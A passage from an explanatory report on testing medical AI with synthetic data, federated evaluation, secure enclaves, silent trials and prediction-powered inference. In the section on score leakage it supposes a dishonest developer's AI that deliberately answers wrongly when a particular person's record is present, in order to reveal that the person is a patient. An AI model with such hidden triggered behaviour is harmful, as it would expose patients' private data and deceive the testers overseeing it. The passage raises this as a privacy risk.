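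Even if the labels were accurate, the score wouldn't apply to ordinary witnesses, because half of the clips are labeled deceptive. Suppose 20 of 100 witnesses lie and a detector correctly classifies 88% of both liars and honest witnesses. It would flag about 18 liars and 10 honest witnesses, so more than a third of the people flagged would be telling the truth. At 60% accuracy, it would flag 12 liars and 32 honest witnesses.

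A better test set would use testimony that was later confirmed or contradicted by independent evidence, such as DNA, phone location data or a security video that neither the witness nor the jury had seen. Researchers would have to label each statement separately, because a witness can lie about one thing and tell the truth about another. The set would still leave out most lies about what someone intended or agreed to in private, because there is rarely independent evidence of either.

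## Can synthetic records replace real ones as a test set?

Whoever generates a synthetic patient record can decide first whether the patient has cancer, so nobody has to establish the diagnosis afterwards. The courtroom clips lacked this advantage because their labels came from trial outcomes. In principle, a synthetic record also describes no real person, so a hospital may be able to share it when it can't share the originals.

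To make synthetic records, a developer fits a statistical model, called a generator, to real ones and then draws new ones from it. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes the diffusion model, a common generator for images. Researchers took brain scans of patients who were tapping their fingers, added random noise until only static was left, and trained the model to reverse the process. The trained model can turn fresh static into a new scan that resembles the originals. For a labeled test set, the developer also gives the generator a label, such as "pneumonia," and it produces a matching image.

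### Fidelity, usefulness and privacy

Developers want synthetic records to resemble real ones (fidelity), to work for the intended purpose (usefulness) and not to reveal whose data went into the generator (privacy). They don't agree on how to measure these qualities. SYNTHIA's *Standardizing Trust* describes a review of 188 life-science publications that found 156 different measures, 142 of them used in only one field.

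The most common measure of fidelity for images is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall distributions of features that a neural network extracts from real and synthetic images. A lower score means a closer match. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) reports scores of 22 and 43 for two sets of synthetic mammograms. Both are in the usual range for such images, but some of the mammograms showed misshapen anatomy, which a score for a whole dataset can easily miss when only a few images are affected.

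*Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit, built at the US Food and Drug Administration, that reports several measures of synthetic images separately, including the share that break at least one anatomical rule. The toolkit revealed biases, a lack of variety and gaps in coverage in synthetic tissue images, mammograms and head scans. But some of its rules are based on the range of values in real reference images, and there were only 16 of these for tissue. With so few, the toolkit could flag a realistic but unusual cell shape as an error, and a developer who deleted every flagged image would make the test set easier.

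Synthetic data can compromise privacy even when nobody copies a record on purpose. In *RELICT-NI*, raters judged 45 of 50 synthetic head CT scans to be copies of real ones, compared with 5 of 50 synthetic scans of blood vessels. Copies make realistic test cases, but they defeat the purpose of generating data. They also make a test set look larger than it is, because 50 copies of ten patients' scans test the AI on only ten patients.

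### Good training data can make a bad test

Most research on the usefulness of synthetic data trains an AI on synthetic data and tests it on real data. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 such imaging studies. AI trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than AI trained on real ones. In outlining an organ or tumor, its median score for overlap with the correct outline was 10.2% lower. Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped a little, with a median gain of 4.3% in classification accuracy. The reviewers had few concerns about bias in only 60 of the studies.

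Some results with newer or different generators are better. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, to produce chest X-rays, eye photographs and CT scans. AI trained only on these images did about as well on real images as AI trained on real data. For pneumonia, the AI trained on generated images had an AUC of 0.877, where guessing would give 0.5. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), generated health records matched real ones as training data on two of four prediction tasks.

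None of this shows whether synthetic data makes a good test set. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues included only studies of training, and data that works for training may not work for testing. Suppose a generator produces only images of textbook pneumonia. An AI trained on them could do reasonably well on real patients, but if a hospital used the same images as a test, nearly every AI would score high. The reverse can also happen. If a generator draws tumor edges slightly wrong, an AI trained on its images will learn the wrong edges, but the images might still show which of two existing products finds more tumors.

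*Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) recommends stricter checks for test data than for training data, because a test set gives accurate estimates only if it represents the intended patients.

### The same models on synthetic and real scans

Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, tested the same models on synthetic and real lung scans, the paired comparison needed to answer this question. They used five publicly available models that read images and text, and tested them on 85,021 synthetic slices and 26,085 real ones. The models had to say whether there was a nodule (a small lump that may be cancer), how large it was and which of the lungs' five lobes it was in. Each question came in four versions, one with the plain image and three with a box, an outline or both around any nodule.

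| Question | Average rank correlation | Best model on synthetic scans was also best on real ones | Same check on each real dataset, without synthetic nodules made from it | Accuracy lost by trusting the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a nodule? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 | 26 of 28 | 0.2 points |
| How large is it? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 | 19 of 28 | 7.0 points |
| Which lobe is it in? | 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 28 | 13.8 points |

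The fourth column matters because the synthetic nodules were modeled on real ones from the same public datasets used for the real test. The two right-hand columns exclude synthetic nodules based on the dataset being tested.

Despite the correlation of 0.80, a hospital that used the synthetic scans to choose a model for locating nodules would have chosen the wrong one every time, because BiomedCLIP, which was always best on real scans, never ranked first on synthetic ones.

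The two correlations of 0.98 are also less impressive than they look. For nodule size, only two of the five models did much better than a trivial guess, so a high correlation mainly required putting those two in the right order. For nodule presence, the researchers drew a box or outline only when there was a nodule, so a model could succeed by answering "yes" whenever it saw a mark. On images without these marks, two of the five models performed at chance. The best model, Lingshu, had a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 on both synthetic and real scans, where chance is 0.5. The synthetic and real results agreed closely, but Lingshu was too inaccurate for clinics to use to find nodules.

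To find out why the lobe question went wrong, Tushar and Rubin used pairs of images from the public synthetic dataset that show the same nodule in its original scan and in a scan from a different source. Accuracy depended more on the nodule for presence and size, but more on the surrounding scan for the lobe. A tester can run this check without real labels, and it might show which rankings not to trust, though three questions are too few to be sure. The fidelity score did not reveal the problem, since the synthetic scans were about as close to real ones, by Fréchet distance, as the real datasets were to one another.

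Simulated images can also show which patients an AI will do worse on. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 simulated mammograms. A program builds virtual breasts, inserts masses into half of them and simulates the path of the X-rays, without using a generator fitted to real images. AI trained on M-SYNTH detected large masses better than small ones and usually did worst in dense breasts, as clinical experience would suggest. AI trained on real mammograms scored lower on the simulated images but showed similar trends. M-SYNTH therefore seems better for showing what makes detection harder than for estimating how often an AI will be right.

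### Small groups and other hospitals

A hospital that holds real test data may still have too few patients from some groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes fitting a generator to the whole real test set, generating many more records for those groups, and scoring the AI on them. The paper uses tables of medical and financial data, not images or conversations.

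It seems odd that this could help, because the generator has no information beyond the real test set. But a score from a small group is noisy. If an AI is right for 80% of a group and the hospital has $n$ patients from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}.$$

With 20 patients, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. A generator can use what it learned from the other patients, such as how blood pressure relates to age, to fill in the small group. If its estimate is typically off by 5 points, it is more accurate than an estimate from the 20 real patients. With 400 real patients, the standard error is only 2 points, and the hospital would do better to use them directly.

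Van Breugel and colleagues compared each estimate with accuracy on a much larger set of real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set alone. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) later developed a mathematical theory for the same situation, where the real test set is small and can't grow.

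The method can also estimate how well an AI will perform on a different population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained prediction models on US cancer records and estimated their accuracy on British patients. They used only basic information about the British patients, such as their ages, and had the generator fill in the rest. The estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 18 for the best alternative, and gave the correct ranking of the models.

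This resembles reweighting a simulated test to match the real case mix, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that British patients of a given age are otherwise like American patients of that age. If British doctors diagnose the disease later than American doctors do, the estimate will be wrong unless the tester also supplies the stage at diagnosis.

The hospital also needs real records to fit the generator. While it has them, it can usually run the AI on them directly. A synthetic copy is therefore most useful for testing the AI on small patient groups, for sharing with outside testers, or for testing new versions after the real records are gone.

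### Cases the generator never learned

If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 patients and the generator learns from 2,000 records, there is a 14% chance that none of those records contains the disease. If that happens, the hospital could generate a million synthetic patients and still have no realistic case of the disease.

An expert who sees one synthetic image at a time can judge whether it looks real, but not which patients the set leaves out. In *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA*, experts could hardly tell synthetic scans from real ones, whether the generator had learned from many scans or few. But by one measure, the synthetic scans covered 44% of the real scans' variety when the generator had learned from few scans, and 82.3% when it had learned from many.

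Van Breugel and colleagues fitted several generators and used the differences between their estimates to calculate a margin of error, which was more reliable than those from the usual methods. This approach can't detect a case that every generator missed, because their estimates may all be similar but wrong.

Formal privacy protection makes the problem worse. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record can't change the generator's output very much. In its strictest form, for any possible result,

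$$P(\text{result with the person})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{result without the person}),$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose a hospital has one patient with a rare disease, and without that patient's record there would be a 1% chance that the synthetic dataset shows the disease at all. With $\varepsilon=1$, including the patient can raise the chance to at most 2.7%. For three patients, the factor is $e^{3\varepsilon}$, so the limit is about 20%. With stronger privacy, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, even ten patients could raise it to only 2.7%.

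A better generator can't get around this limit, because the privacy guarantee must hide whether any one person was in the data. Synthetic records of common diseases lose much less accuracy, since hundreds of patients can together have a large effect on the synthetic data. A hospital that wants to know how an AI handles its rarest patients should therefore test the AI internally on their real records, where it can protect those patients by adding noise to the score it reports.

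### Wrong labels and tidy labels

A generator can also produce a convincing image of the wrong disease. In *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, two pathologists rated synthetic images of pancreatic tumors on a four-point scale, which included a grade for images that looked real but didn't show the tumor type on the label. If such an image were in a test set, an AI that correctly identified the tumor would be marked wrong.

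If a share $e$ of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, the difference between two models' scores shrinks to $1-2e$ times its real size. With 10% of labels wrong, models that are right 95% and 85% of the time would score 86% and 78%. Their order would still be correct, but the tester would need more cases to be confident of it. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the generator gives every tumor it labels malignant an unusually dark edge, an AI that relies on dark edges could beat one that recognizes cancer.

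The link between record and label can also be too simple. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models on records from Synthea, the rule-based program described earlier. Different kinds of model all predicted lung cancer and stroke almost perfectly, because the records followed rules the models could learn. The paper treats these results as a basic check, not evidence of performance on real patients. Such a test also can't rank the models, since their scores are all nearly the same.

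### When the generator and the AI are related

A developer with no real data might generate one synthetic dataset, train an AI on part of it and test on the rest. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) warns that this biases the result, because the AI can learn quirks of the generator that also appear in the test data. It suggests fitting several generators separately and testing each AI on data from the generators not used to train it. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, since generators of the same design fitted to the same records can share mistakes.

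AI trained on M-SYNTH scored higher on M-SYNTH's synthetic images than AI trained on real mammograms did. This result could mislead a buyer, because a higher score on synthetic images is no reason to expect the AI to do better with patients.

General-purpose generators could cause a subtler version of the problem. Google makes both Nano Banana and MedGemma, one of the five models in Tushar and Rubin's study. If the two were trained on similar images, a test made with Nano Banana might favor MedGemma over the other four models. This is speculation, but a tester could check it by repeating the comparison with another company's generator and seeing whether the ranking changes.

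### Statistical tests and regulators

*Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) reports a new statistical test for synthetic images, developed by researchers at Virginia Tech and three other universities and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The test uses computational topology, which describes the shape of complex data, for example by its connected regions and holes. The researchers used it to compare synthetic mammograms with real ones at different radiation doses. Researchers at William & Mary also developed a test that compares real and synthetic brain scans across the whole brain and allows for statistical uncertainty.

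Such tests are more rigorous than asking experts whether an image looks real, and a clear failure is a good reason to reject a dataset. But passing is evidence only of fidelity. The statistician Yulia Gel, who helped develop the mammogram test, wants trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with people. Checking that requires comparing the conclusions as well as the images. Researchers have done this at least once. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* describes a fully simulated trial that compared two kinds of mammography and got the same result as a real study of hundreds of women. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be luck because the trial compared only two methods.

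The FDA says M-SYNTH "cannot fully replace real patient data" in evaluations, and describes it as a tool for developing AI or comparing its performance. In May 2026, the agency set the same limit on T-SYNTH, a related set that adds 3D breast images. It warns that synthetic images may lack the variety of real patients, and that testers could misjudge an AI because synthetic and real data differ. The FDA is also exploring synthetic data as a way to shorten device trials, according to Healthcare in Europe, and Gel's team is discussing its test with the agency.

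These descriptions of research tools aren't approval rules, so they don't specify how much real evidence a company needs. The question is also unsettled in Europe. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper Yalic wrote with a European working group, lists legal governance and benchmarking standards among the open problems. A company seeking approval for a mammography AI could reasonably use synthetic images to show how its accuracy changes with breast density or mass size, but it should plan to measure the accuracy itself on real patients.

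## Can AI be tested on real data without copying or keeping it?

A company can test its mammography AI on real patients without receiving their scans if hospitals run the AI themselves and send back only the scores. This method, called federated evaluation, suits data that a hospital may keep but not share. If nobody may keep the data for long, a clinic can run the AI on cases as they come in, or score a recording and then delete it.

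### A federated test, step by step

The non-profit consortium MLCommons designed MedPerf, an open platform for federated evaluation. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a test runs. A committee, which might include clinicians, regulators and patient groups, first defines the task. For a test of AI that outlines brain tumors, the committee would specify which patients to include, what counts as tumor and how to score an outline.

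The committee then supplies three programs. The first converts a hospital's data to a common format and checks it for errors, the second contains an example AI, and the third compares the AI's predictions with the correct labels. Each comes in a container, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run the same way on different computers. Developers enter the test by putting their own AI in the same kind of container.

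Each hospital labels its own cases, prepares them with the first program and registers the dataset by describing it to MedPerf without uploading it. Once the committee has approved the dataset and the AI, hospital staff download the AI, review it for safety and run it on their own computers, which can be offline during the run. Staff then look at the results file and decide whether to upload it. MedPerf's server stores the scores and a record of who ran what, but no patient data.

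Hospitals that share data usually need a legal agreement, which can take months to negotiate. Karargyris and colleagues hope to shorten the negotiation with standard terms, such as a ban on reverse-engineering the AI. The ban matters because developers in a federated evaluation hand over their model instead of receiving data, and so take on some of the risk.

### 41 models at 32 institutions

Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, used MedPerf to test 41 models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. The test covered 2,625 cases at 32 institutions on six continents, and 24 of the institutions had contributed nothing to the training data. The main score was the Dice coefficient,

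$$\frac{2\,|Y\cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y|+|\hat{Y}|},$$

where $Y$ is the region an expert marked, $\hat{Y}$ is the region the AI marked, and the bars mean the size of a region. It is 1 if the two outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Two experts outlining the same tumor score about 0.83 on average.

The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions but did worse at several, and it failed badly on some scans even at hospitals that had supplied training data. Scores varied much more between institutions than between the best models at any one institution. A hospital choosing among those models would therefore learn more from testing them on its own scans than from small differences on a leaderboard.

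Setting up the software at every site took several weeks of emails and video calls. Technical problems kept five institutions from running all the models, and the researchers left four institutions out of the ranking. The computing was manageable, as all 41 models needed 86 hours for 100 patients on a single graphics processor. MLCommons says that MedPerf lets researchers evaluate several models at the same hospitals "in hours instead of months." That speed seems achievable only at sites that already have the software.

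Federated tests of language models have been simpler so far. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions each collected 500 radiology reports, 100 in each of five categories such as pneumonia or a broken neck. Each site locally ran the same script, which used the same language model and prompt to look for the diagnosis in each report. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, researchers wrote the prompt at the Mayo Clinic, and it gave consistent results at all six sites when compared with each site's own labels.

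This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a prompt elsewhere. But the sites listed in *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Moassefi, 2025) are large academic centers, and small hospitals may write their reports differently. Using a fixed 100 reports per category also makes the sites easier to compare but the case mix unrealistic.

### Combining the scores

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of 900 cases at one hospital and 60% of 100 cases at another. Pooling the cases gives 87%, because the AI was right 870 times out of 1,000. Averaging the two hospitals gives 75%. In general,

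$$\text{pooled accuracy}=\frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k},\qquad \text{site average}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of cases at hospital $k$ and $s_k$ is the AI's accuracy there. The pooled figure answers how often the AI is right for a typical patient in the test, and the site average how well it does at a typical hospital. The choice can decide which AI wins:

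| | Large hospital (900 cases) | Small hospital (100 cases) | Pooled | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| Second AI | 86% | 80% | 85.4% | 83% |

Zenk and colleagues gave every institution equal weight in their ranking so that a few large hospitals couldn't dominate it. But small hospitals' scores are noisy, so equal weighting makes the average less precise. For the first AI, the standard error is 2.5 points for the site average, compared with 1 point for the pooled figure. A buyer should also ask for each hospital's score, since neither summary shows that the first AI is wrong 40% of the time at one hospital.

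Some measures, such as the AUC, can't be calculated from site scores. The AUC compares each sick patient's risk score with each healthy patient's, including those at other hospitals. Suppose an AI gives every pneumonia patient a risk score of 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.6 at hospital A, but 0.5 and 0.2 at hospital B, which has a different scanner. The AUC is a perfect 1 at each hospital, but pneumonia patients from B score lower than healthy patients from A. If the two hospitals have the same number of sick patients and the same number of healthy patients, these pairs make up a quarter of the total, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

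The average AUC of 1 is the right figure here if each hospital sets its own alarm threshold, but it is misleading if they share one, because no single threshold separates the sick from the healthy at both hospitals. Calculating the pooled AUC requires each hospital to report how many sick and healthy patients fall into each narrow band of risk scores.

Other statistics need several rounds of messages. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* split an Israeli dataset into the Tel Aviv area and the rest of the country to imitate two institutions. To fit one risk model to both parts, each site sent summary calculations to a central computer, received updated model settings, and repeated this until the settings stopped changing.

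For simpler measures, asking for counts instead of percentages is usually enough. For example, two courts' word error rates can be combined exactly if each court reports its total errors and total words.

### How a score can leak, and what noise costs

A score contains far less information than a medical record, but it can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose a clinic reports that an AI correctly predicted the HIV status of 18 of 20 patients. The next day the clinic adds one patient and reports 18 of 21. The AI must have been wrong about the new patient, so anyone who knows that it predicted "negative" for her now knows that she has HIV.

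A dishonest developer could also build an AI that gives wrong answers whenever a particular person's record is in the test. If the score drops sharply, the developer knows that the person is a patient at the hospital. Keeping the AI offline doesn't prevent this, since the hospital sends the developer the score. Reviewing the AI before the test might, but it's hard to find hidden behavior in a large model.

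Differential privacy, which can protect people whose records go into a generator, can protect them here too. If the number of cases $n$ is public, changing one patient's record can change the accuracy by at most $1/n$. The hospital hides that change by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The noise has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{n\varepsilon},$$

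where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The table shows what this costs with $\varepsilon=1$ and an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Cases | Standard error without noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 7.1 points | 11.4 points |

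The noise makes almost no difference with 500 cases, but with 20 it is nearly as large as the existing uncertainty. Small groups therefore lose the most precision, though they can recover some if many hospitals take part. If 25 hospitals each report a noisy score for 20 patients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

The hospital also has to add more noise to each score as it releases more of them, because each one reveals a little more about the same patients. Under the simplest accounting, a hospital that wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 for 41 models has to give each model 1/41 of it. The noise on a score from 500 cases then rises from 0.3 points to almost 12, which is too much to rank good models. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but the hospital may do better to publish fewer scores. Staff who are already allowed to see the records can still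 use the exact scores.

### Secure research environments

Developers can also bring their code into a secure research environment, where staff check everything that leaves. *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* describes a British network of seven organizations that hold the health records of 57 million people. A coordinating center sends all seven the same analysis scripts. Each organization runs them on its own records, removes any count below its own minimum and can hold the results in an "airlock" for checking before release. The network does medical research rather than AI testing, but a developer could use the same arrangement to score an AI that reads structured records.

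Removing small counts is simpler than adding noise but gives weaker protection. If a hospital publishes the score for all its patients and for everyone except a small group, a reader can work out the small group's score by subtraction.

The University Hospital of Lausanne tested six language models this way on its own server, using French records from patients who had agreed to research use (*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, 2026). In one test, the researchers hid two invented sentences about a purple dinosaur in real discharge letters and asked the models what color the dinosaur was. The best model had an F1 score of 99.8%. In another, the models had to find the side effects of immunotherapy in 400 real letters, and the best score was 0.35 out of 1. Both tests used real documents, but only the second included a question that a doctor would ask, so a test on real data can still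 be too artificial to be useful.

The hospital's rules didn't allow it to send patient data to outside services, and it had only three graphics cards, so it chose models with at most 24 billion parameters. Its results therefore don't show how well the best current models would do. A hospital generally can't run those models on its own computers, because their developers keep the model files secret.

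A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into, could let testers use real data without copying or keeping it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports a test of a Google model inside one. Google couldn't see the test questions, and the testers couldn't see the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the testers as the Singapore AI Safety Institute and an organization called AVERI. The test used unpublished prompts, not patient records, but the same method could let a hospital test a proprietary model on confidential conversations.

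MedPerf can now also run in enclaves on Google's cloud, where the system receives patient data only after a cryptographic check shows that it is running the approved code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). But this wouldn't satisfy a rule that records must stay on the hospital's own machines.

Running a model on local hardware doesn't by itself keep patient information secure, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which describes an isolated system at University Hospital Bonn. For instance, if the test software logs every prompt, it creates the copy that the clinic promised not to keep.

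### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an AI runs on live cases but the people who make the decisions don't see its output. For example, an emergency department could have an AI read every chest X-ray as it comes in, save the AI's answers, and compare them with the final diagnoses a month later. This tests the AI on the hospital's current mix of patients and on the hospital's own computer systems, where images may arrive late or with the wrong label.

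Testing an AI silently also keeps the correct answer independent of it. A lack of independence was a problem in the Boston study of AMIE. If the physicians hadn't seen AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses until afterwards, AMIE couldn't have influenced them directly, although talking to it might still have changed what patients told them.

A therapy clinic that can't keep recordings could test an AI's predictions in a silent trial. With the client's permission, the AI could listen to a session, predict whether the client will come back, and store only the prediction. The clinic would know a few weeks later whether the AI was right.

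A silent trial can't show whether the AI improves care, because nobody acts on the output. The doctors in rural China who often didn't do what they knew they should for suspected tuberculosis might also ignore correct advice from an AI. Ordinary treatment can also make a good prediction look wrong. If the AI predicts that a patient will get worse, but a nurse notices the same signs and prevents it, the warning counts as a false alarm.

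The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the AI seems to have detected an emergency the doctors missed. Someone outside the treating team could review urgent warnings and step in when necessary. The researchers should then report those cases separately, since the AI's warnings influenced the patients' care.

### Scoring a conversation before deleting it

A general practice in England that records its consultations for an AI scribe could score the scribe's notes before deleting the recordings. Two clinicians would compare each note with its recording and count the omissions, wrong details and invented details, as the Bristol researchers did for acted consultations. The practice would save the counts with the type of consultation and the scribe's version number, then delete the recording.

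The saved record can still reveal sensitive information about a patient. "Rash, version 3, two omissions" reveals little, but "left out the patient's drinking" is sensitive. The two clinicians should score separately and settle their disagreements before the recording is deleted, because nobody can check it afterwards. If the practice later wants to know whether the scribe makes more mistakes when a relative is present, it can find out only if someone noted who was in the room.

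Deletion also makes it harder to compare software versions, but the practice can avoid much of the problem by running the old and new versions on the same new recordings. Suppose it scores 200 consultations a month and about 80% of notes have no serious error. If it compares this month's score for the new version with last month's score for the old one, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{200}}=4.0\text{ points}.$$

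If both versions process the same 200 recordings, and only one of them makes a serious error in 10% of the consultations, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{200}}=2.2\text{ points}.$$

To be that precise with separate recordings, the practice would need about 640 consultations for each version. Testing both versions on the same recordings requires the vendor to keep the old version running for a while after the new one comes out.

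### Labels and consent

All these methods need someone to determine the right answer for each case, and if the data can't leave the site, local staff have to do it. In *Cross-Institutional Validation of a novel LLM-Based Cardiac Event Extraction framework*, Cao, Lloyd and colleagues (2026) report that finding heart problems in patients' records by hand took two hours per patient, or 822 hours in total. At that rate, labeling the records of 500 patients at each of six hospitals would take 6,000 hours. Radiology reports are much quicker to label, which may be one reason they appear in early federated tests of language models.

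AI can speed up labeling but may bias the test results. Many of the institutions in the brain tumor study started from outlines drawn by existing AI models, including one called nnU-Net, and had experts correct them. Four of the five top-ranked models in the test were built with nnU-Net. These models may have been the best, but if the experts left some of nnU-Net's small mistakes uncorrected, similar models would have scored higher for repeating them.

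Local labels also vary in quality. After the brain tumor study, some institutions shared their test cases, and one of the organizers reviewed 1,201 of them. In 125 (10.4%), the label had a major error, such as an empty outline. In 43 cases, someone had marked blood as tumor. Removing the 125 cases didn't change the results significantly, possibly because the training data contained some of the same mistakes. Nobody outside the hospitals could check the cases that weren't shared.

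Staff at each hospital could look for label errors by checking the cases where a good AI disagrees most with the label. Zenk and colleagues found 54.4% of the major errors in the fifth of cases where an earlier competition's winning model agreed least with the labels. But if staff correct only those cases, they will fix errors that lower the AI's score and miss errors that raise it, so they should also check a random sample.

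Hospitals may also use different labeling standards without anyone making a mistake. If one labels "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another doesn't, the same AI can get different scores on identical patients. Mitchell reports that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. Differences in patients, scanners or labeling could explain this gap. MedPerf lets each committee write software that puts data into a common format, but according to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), MedPerf lacks a complete system for matching the format and meaning of different hospitals' data. To find out whether labeling is the cause, the hospitals could all label the same small set of shareable cases and compare their answers.

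Real data can also leave out people who refuse to take part. The Lausanne researchers used only records from patients who had consented, and some of the Stockholm therapy patients declined because they didn't want to be recorded. Suppose 70% of patients consent and the AI is right for 90% of them. If it is right for 75% of the others, its accuracy across all patients is 85.5%. Without any information about the others, a tester can only say that this accuracy is between 63% and 93%. Testing more patients doesn't narrow that range if the consent rate stays the same.

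### Stored conversations contain replies to the old system

The most serious limit affects chatbots, because a stored conversation contains a client's answers to the old chatbot's questions, and a new chatbot may ask different ones.

The problem grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose the new chatbot has a 70% chance at each turn of asking for the same information as the old one. After eight turns, the stored replies would still fit in only about 58 of 1,000 conversations ($0.7^8 \approx 6\%$). These conversations would also be the least useful for judging whether the new chatbot is better, because the two chatbots would have behaved most alike in them.

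Stored conversations can't show how a client would have answered a new chatbot, so OpenAI had the new model write only the next reply in its study of such conversations. A clinic could do the same before deleting its chats. It could learn how the new chatbot responds when a client has just said that they want to die, but not whether the chatbot would have led a client who was hiding this to disclose it. Testing the chatbot at more hospitals or in a secure enclave doesn't remove this limit, because every archive has it. Silent trials have it too, since a silent chatbot can only follow a conversation that somebody else is leading.

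The only way to find out how people answer a new chatbot is to have some of them talk to it. A clinic could randomly assign consenting patients to the old or new version, as Google did with the five versions of SymptomAI, and score each conversation before deleting it. A clinician may have to supervise every chat, so the clinic would probably get dozens of conversations rather than thousands. The chatbot should also pass tests with actors or simulated users before real patients talk to it.

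## How can a few real cases correct a large simulated test?

A clinic that supervises every chat might collect 200 real conversations with a new intake assistant, and it could run 5,000 simulated ones overnight. The real conversations are too few for a precise score, and the simulated ones may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many AI predictions that are easy to produce. For simple averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics.

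To use it, the clinic builds a simulated copy of each of the 200 real patients and has the assistant interview the copy as well. The average difference between the real and simulated results shows how far off the simulation is, and the clinic corrects the large simulated score by that amount:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first sum is over the $N$ simulated patients who have no real counterpart, and $f_j$ is 1 if the assistant succeeds with patient $j$ and 0 if it fails. The second is over the $n$ real patients, where $Y_i$ is the result with the real patient and $f_i$ the result with the copy. The variance of the corrected score is

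$$\frac{\text{var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{var}(Y-f)}{n},$$

and its square root is the standard error. Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how unpredictable the simulation's errors are, because the correction removes a steady bias but not random mistakes.

### Two simulators, 200 real patients

Suppose the assistant succeeds with 136 of the 200 real patients (68%), and the clinic tries two simulators.

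| | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success with patient and copy | 126 | 134 |
| Success with copy only | 32 | 12 |
| Success with patient only | 10 | 2 |
| Failure with both | 32 | 52 |
| Score on the 5,000 other simulated patients | 80% | 74% |
| Correction | −11 points | −5 points |
| Corrected score | 69% | 69% |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |

For the first simulator, the correction is (10 − 32)/200, or −11 points. The variance of $Y-f$ is 42/200 − 0.11², or about 0.198, so the standard error is

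$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{5000}+\frac{0.198}{200}}=3.2\text{ points}.$$

The 200 real cases alone give a standard error of 3.3 points. Adding the 5,000 simulated conversations improved precision about as much as 13 more real cases would have. With the second simulator, the result is as precise as one from about 580 real cases.

The first simulator gave the same result as the real patient 79% of the time, and the second did so 93% of the time. If the first had made 58 mistakes (40 false successes and 18 false failures) instead of 42, its overall score and correction would have been the same, but the standard error would have been 3.8 points, and the clinic would have done better to ignore the simulation.

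Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by adding a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n)$$

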